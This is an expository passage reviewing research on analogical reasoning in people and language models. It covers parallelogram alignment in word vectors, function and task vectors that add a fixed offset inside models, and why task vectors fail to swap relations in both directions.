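### Producing an analogy and judging one

People may be poor at producing analogies but good at recognising them. To test this, Liu and colleagues gave 846 problems from the 2020 study to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and collected forty answers per problem from each model. They had 390 people rate a selection of human and model answers on a seven-point scale.

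Answers from five of the six models received higher average ratings than people's answers, by 0.08 to 0.18 points. For *diary* : *person* :: *crown* : ?, models gave *monarch*, which scored 4.00, while the best human answer, *king*, scored 3.50. The advantage largely disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answers, so it came mainly from the many weak answers that people gave.

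To find out what made a completion good, Liu and colleagues measured its parallelogram alignment, the cosine between the two pairs' offsets in GloVe. A completion with alignment one standard deviation higher tended to be rated 0.193 standard deviations higher (the standardised coefficient, β). When they repeated the test with vectors from inside four of the language models, β fell to between 0.033 and 0.094. The models' analogies therefore tend to form parallelograms in GloVe, but there is little sign of the same parallelograms in the models' own vectors.

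Similarity to the third word did not explain why people preferred the models' answers. The more similar the models' answers were to that word, compared with people's answers, the smaller the models' advantage in the ratings.

Yet similarity to the third word still predicted the completions people and models produced, with a better mean rank than the parallelogram. This was true even after Liu and colleagues adjusted the GloVe vectors to make the parallelograms more exact. People's answers then had a mean rank of 17,800 under third-word similarity and 39,269 under the parallelogram.

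A mean rank depends heavily on a rule's worst failures. Suppose one rule ranks nine answers first and a tenth 50,000th. Its mean rank is about 5,000. A rule that ranks all ten 100th has a mean rank of 100, although it puts none of them near the top. In Liu and colleagues' data, 1% of people's completions accounted for half of the parallelogram's mean rank. With the original GloVe vectors, the parallelogram placed more of people's answers among its top candidates than similarity did, and similarity overtook it at rank 33.

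Extreme failures can't explain the earlier result, because Peterson and colleagues also counted how often each rule gave the better rank, with every answer weighted equally. The two papers' results are consistent if the parallelogram is better at finding a few strong answers and similarity is better at predicting the many looser ones. Someone who can't think of a word that preserves the relation can still write down a word related to the analogy's third word, whereas a rater is given the answer and only has to check the relation.

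The support for the parallelogram as a model of judgement is modest. The correlation between alignment and ratings was 0.19, so alignment accounts for less than 4% of the variation in ratings. Alignment also ignores the lengths of the offsets, which would have to be equal under a translation. Adjusting GloVe raised the share of people's answers that the parallelogram ranked first from 4.8% to 9.8%, but this took training on 123,454 analogies, so the increase doesn't show what text alone produces.

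Some disagreements between people and models came from word pairs that have more than one relation. For *diary* : *person* :: *biography* : ?, people answered *author* and models answered *subject*. Either answer is right, depending on whether the person writes the diary or appears in it. No single offset for *diary* : *person* can represent both readings exactly.

### Adding a fixed vector inside a language model

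A model may compute by adding vectors even if its word vectors form only weak parallelograms, because the arrangement of the vectors doesn't always match the computation. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the months lie on a circle, but the model doesn't compute with them by rotating it.

Each layer of a language model adds vectors to a running total, from which the model finally predicts the next word. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) converted this total into a word after each layer of GPT-2 Medium, a small model. When they asked for the capital of Poland, the total converted to *Poland* for several layers and then to *Warsaw* at layer 19. They copied the vector that caused the switch and inserted it while the model was processing *China* among random words, with no mention of capitals, and the prediction changed to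 *Beijing*.

Merullo and colleagues tested whether a constant offset, one vector taken from a single example, would work for every word in a task. The tasks were naming a country's capital, capitalising a word and forming the past tense. Adding the vector made the right answer the model's top prediction for 53.5% of words to capitalise, 21.3% of world capitals and 7.8% of past tenses. Like the open test, this experiment let the model return the input word. The vector had no real effect for about 37% of the world capitals, where the top prediction usually remained the country.

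The intervention also replaced part of the computation in several layers at once while the rest continued, so its total effect need not be a pure translation. In GPT-J, a larger model, the method worked well for capitalising words but only weakly for capital cities and tense. Relations in which several inputs share an answer, such as people and their nationalities, showed no sign of the switch from input to answer. Merullo and colleagues found that subtracting the capitalising vector made words lowercase, as the inverse of a translation should, but they report no such test for the other two relations.

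Parallelograms may be hard to see in a model's raw vectors because the vectors also contain unrelated information, such as spelling. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tried to remove this information from Llama-2-7b's word vectors by multiplying each one by a matrix. They built the matrix from 80 of the model's attention heads, components that move information between words, choosing heads that copy word meanings from earlier text. Arithmetic such as *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* then gave the right word 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the raw vectors. A matrix built from heads that copy exact spellings worked better for many changes of form, such as *coding* − *code* + *dance* = *dancing*.

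Feucht and colleagues still test a constant offset here, but in a looser sense. Because L is linear, the condition

L(a* − a) = L(b* − b)

allows the two original offsets to differ in any way that L removes. A relation can therefore be a translation of the part of the vectors concerned with meaning without being a translation of the whole space. Feucht and colleagues searched only the words in each task, which is much easier than searching a full vocabulary. They did allow the input words as answers, and for simple tasks such as present participles the wrong answer was often one of them.

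In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) controlled the relation completely by inventing two sets of ten items, giving both the same pattern of internal relations, and pairing the items one to one. A small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learned most of the pairs and then completed those it had not seen. As its accuracy rose, the vector for a special symbol meaning "go to the partner" became more parallel to the difference between the starting item's input vector and the answer's output vector. The network had learned to apply the pairing largely by adding one vector.

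A translation suits this setting well. The map runs in one direction between two separate sets, so it is a partial bijection and never has to return an item to its starting point. In Gemma 2, Minegishi and colleagues measured only the distance between paired items, which shrank in the later layers as the right answer became more probable. This measurement doesn't test for a constant offset, because paired items can move closer together while their offsets point in unrelated directions.

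### Applying a relation and reversing it

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, studied how models use the first pair in questions such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to". They kept only questions for which the model knew both facts. When a model failed, they replaced the first pair with one from a question it had solved. This changed the model's behavior in up to 38.4% of the failures. Copying internal vectors from one position in the question to another corrected the answer in up to 38.1% of the remaining failures. They conclude that a model can identify a relation and still fail to apply it.

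Lee and colleagues traced where information flows, so their experiments don't show whether the relation is an offset or some other map. But replacing one example pair with another made a difference, which it wouldn't have if every pair gave the model the same offset.

A more direct test of symmetry is whether one vector can make a model swap words in both directions. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied this in Llama-7B with "task vectors", which resemble function vectors. They extracted the vectors from prompts containing ten examples and tested each relation forwards, backwards and as a swap, in which *a* should give *A* and *B* should give *b*. The table shows the percent accuracy of the task vector and, for comparison, of a prompt containing ten examples of the swap.

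| Relation | Forwards | Backwards | Swap | Swap, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 91 | 99 | 55 | 100 |
| Singular and plural | 78 | 89 | 51 | 76 |
| Present and past tense | 91 | 96 | 33 | 52 |
| English and French | 84 | 70 | 35 | 54 |
| Opposites | – | – | 73 | 83 |

A vector that always worked in only one direction would get about half of the swaps right, so the 55% for letter case is close to what a vector that can't swap would score. The model usually produced the right letter but didn't reliably produce the right case. Letter case is the clearest result because the model made every swap correctly when it had the examples. For the past tense, it got only 52% of swaps right even with examples, so the task vector isn't the only source of difficulty.

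Task vectors allow a wider class of maps than constant offsets do, since later layers can transform them nonlinearly. Dong and colleagues explain the failure with a simplified transformer, in which a task vector acts like a single example and can produce only a rank-one matrix W. Such a matrix sends every vector to a multiple of one fixed vector. If W swaps **x** and **y**, both must lie on the same line, so **y** = c**x** for some number c. Applying W twice then gives c²**x**, which must equal **x**, so c is 1 or −1. W can therefore swap two vectors only if they are identical or exact opposites.

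Dong and colleagues treat antonyms as the case where **y** = −**x**, which would explain the 73%. They don't report measuring whether antonyms have opposite vectors, and antonyms tend to appear in similar contexts, which usually gives words similar vectors. Alternatively, the model may already have learned "opposite of" as a single relation that works both ways, whereas an instruction that turns present verbs into past and past verbs into present is rarely useful in ordinary text.
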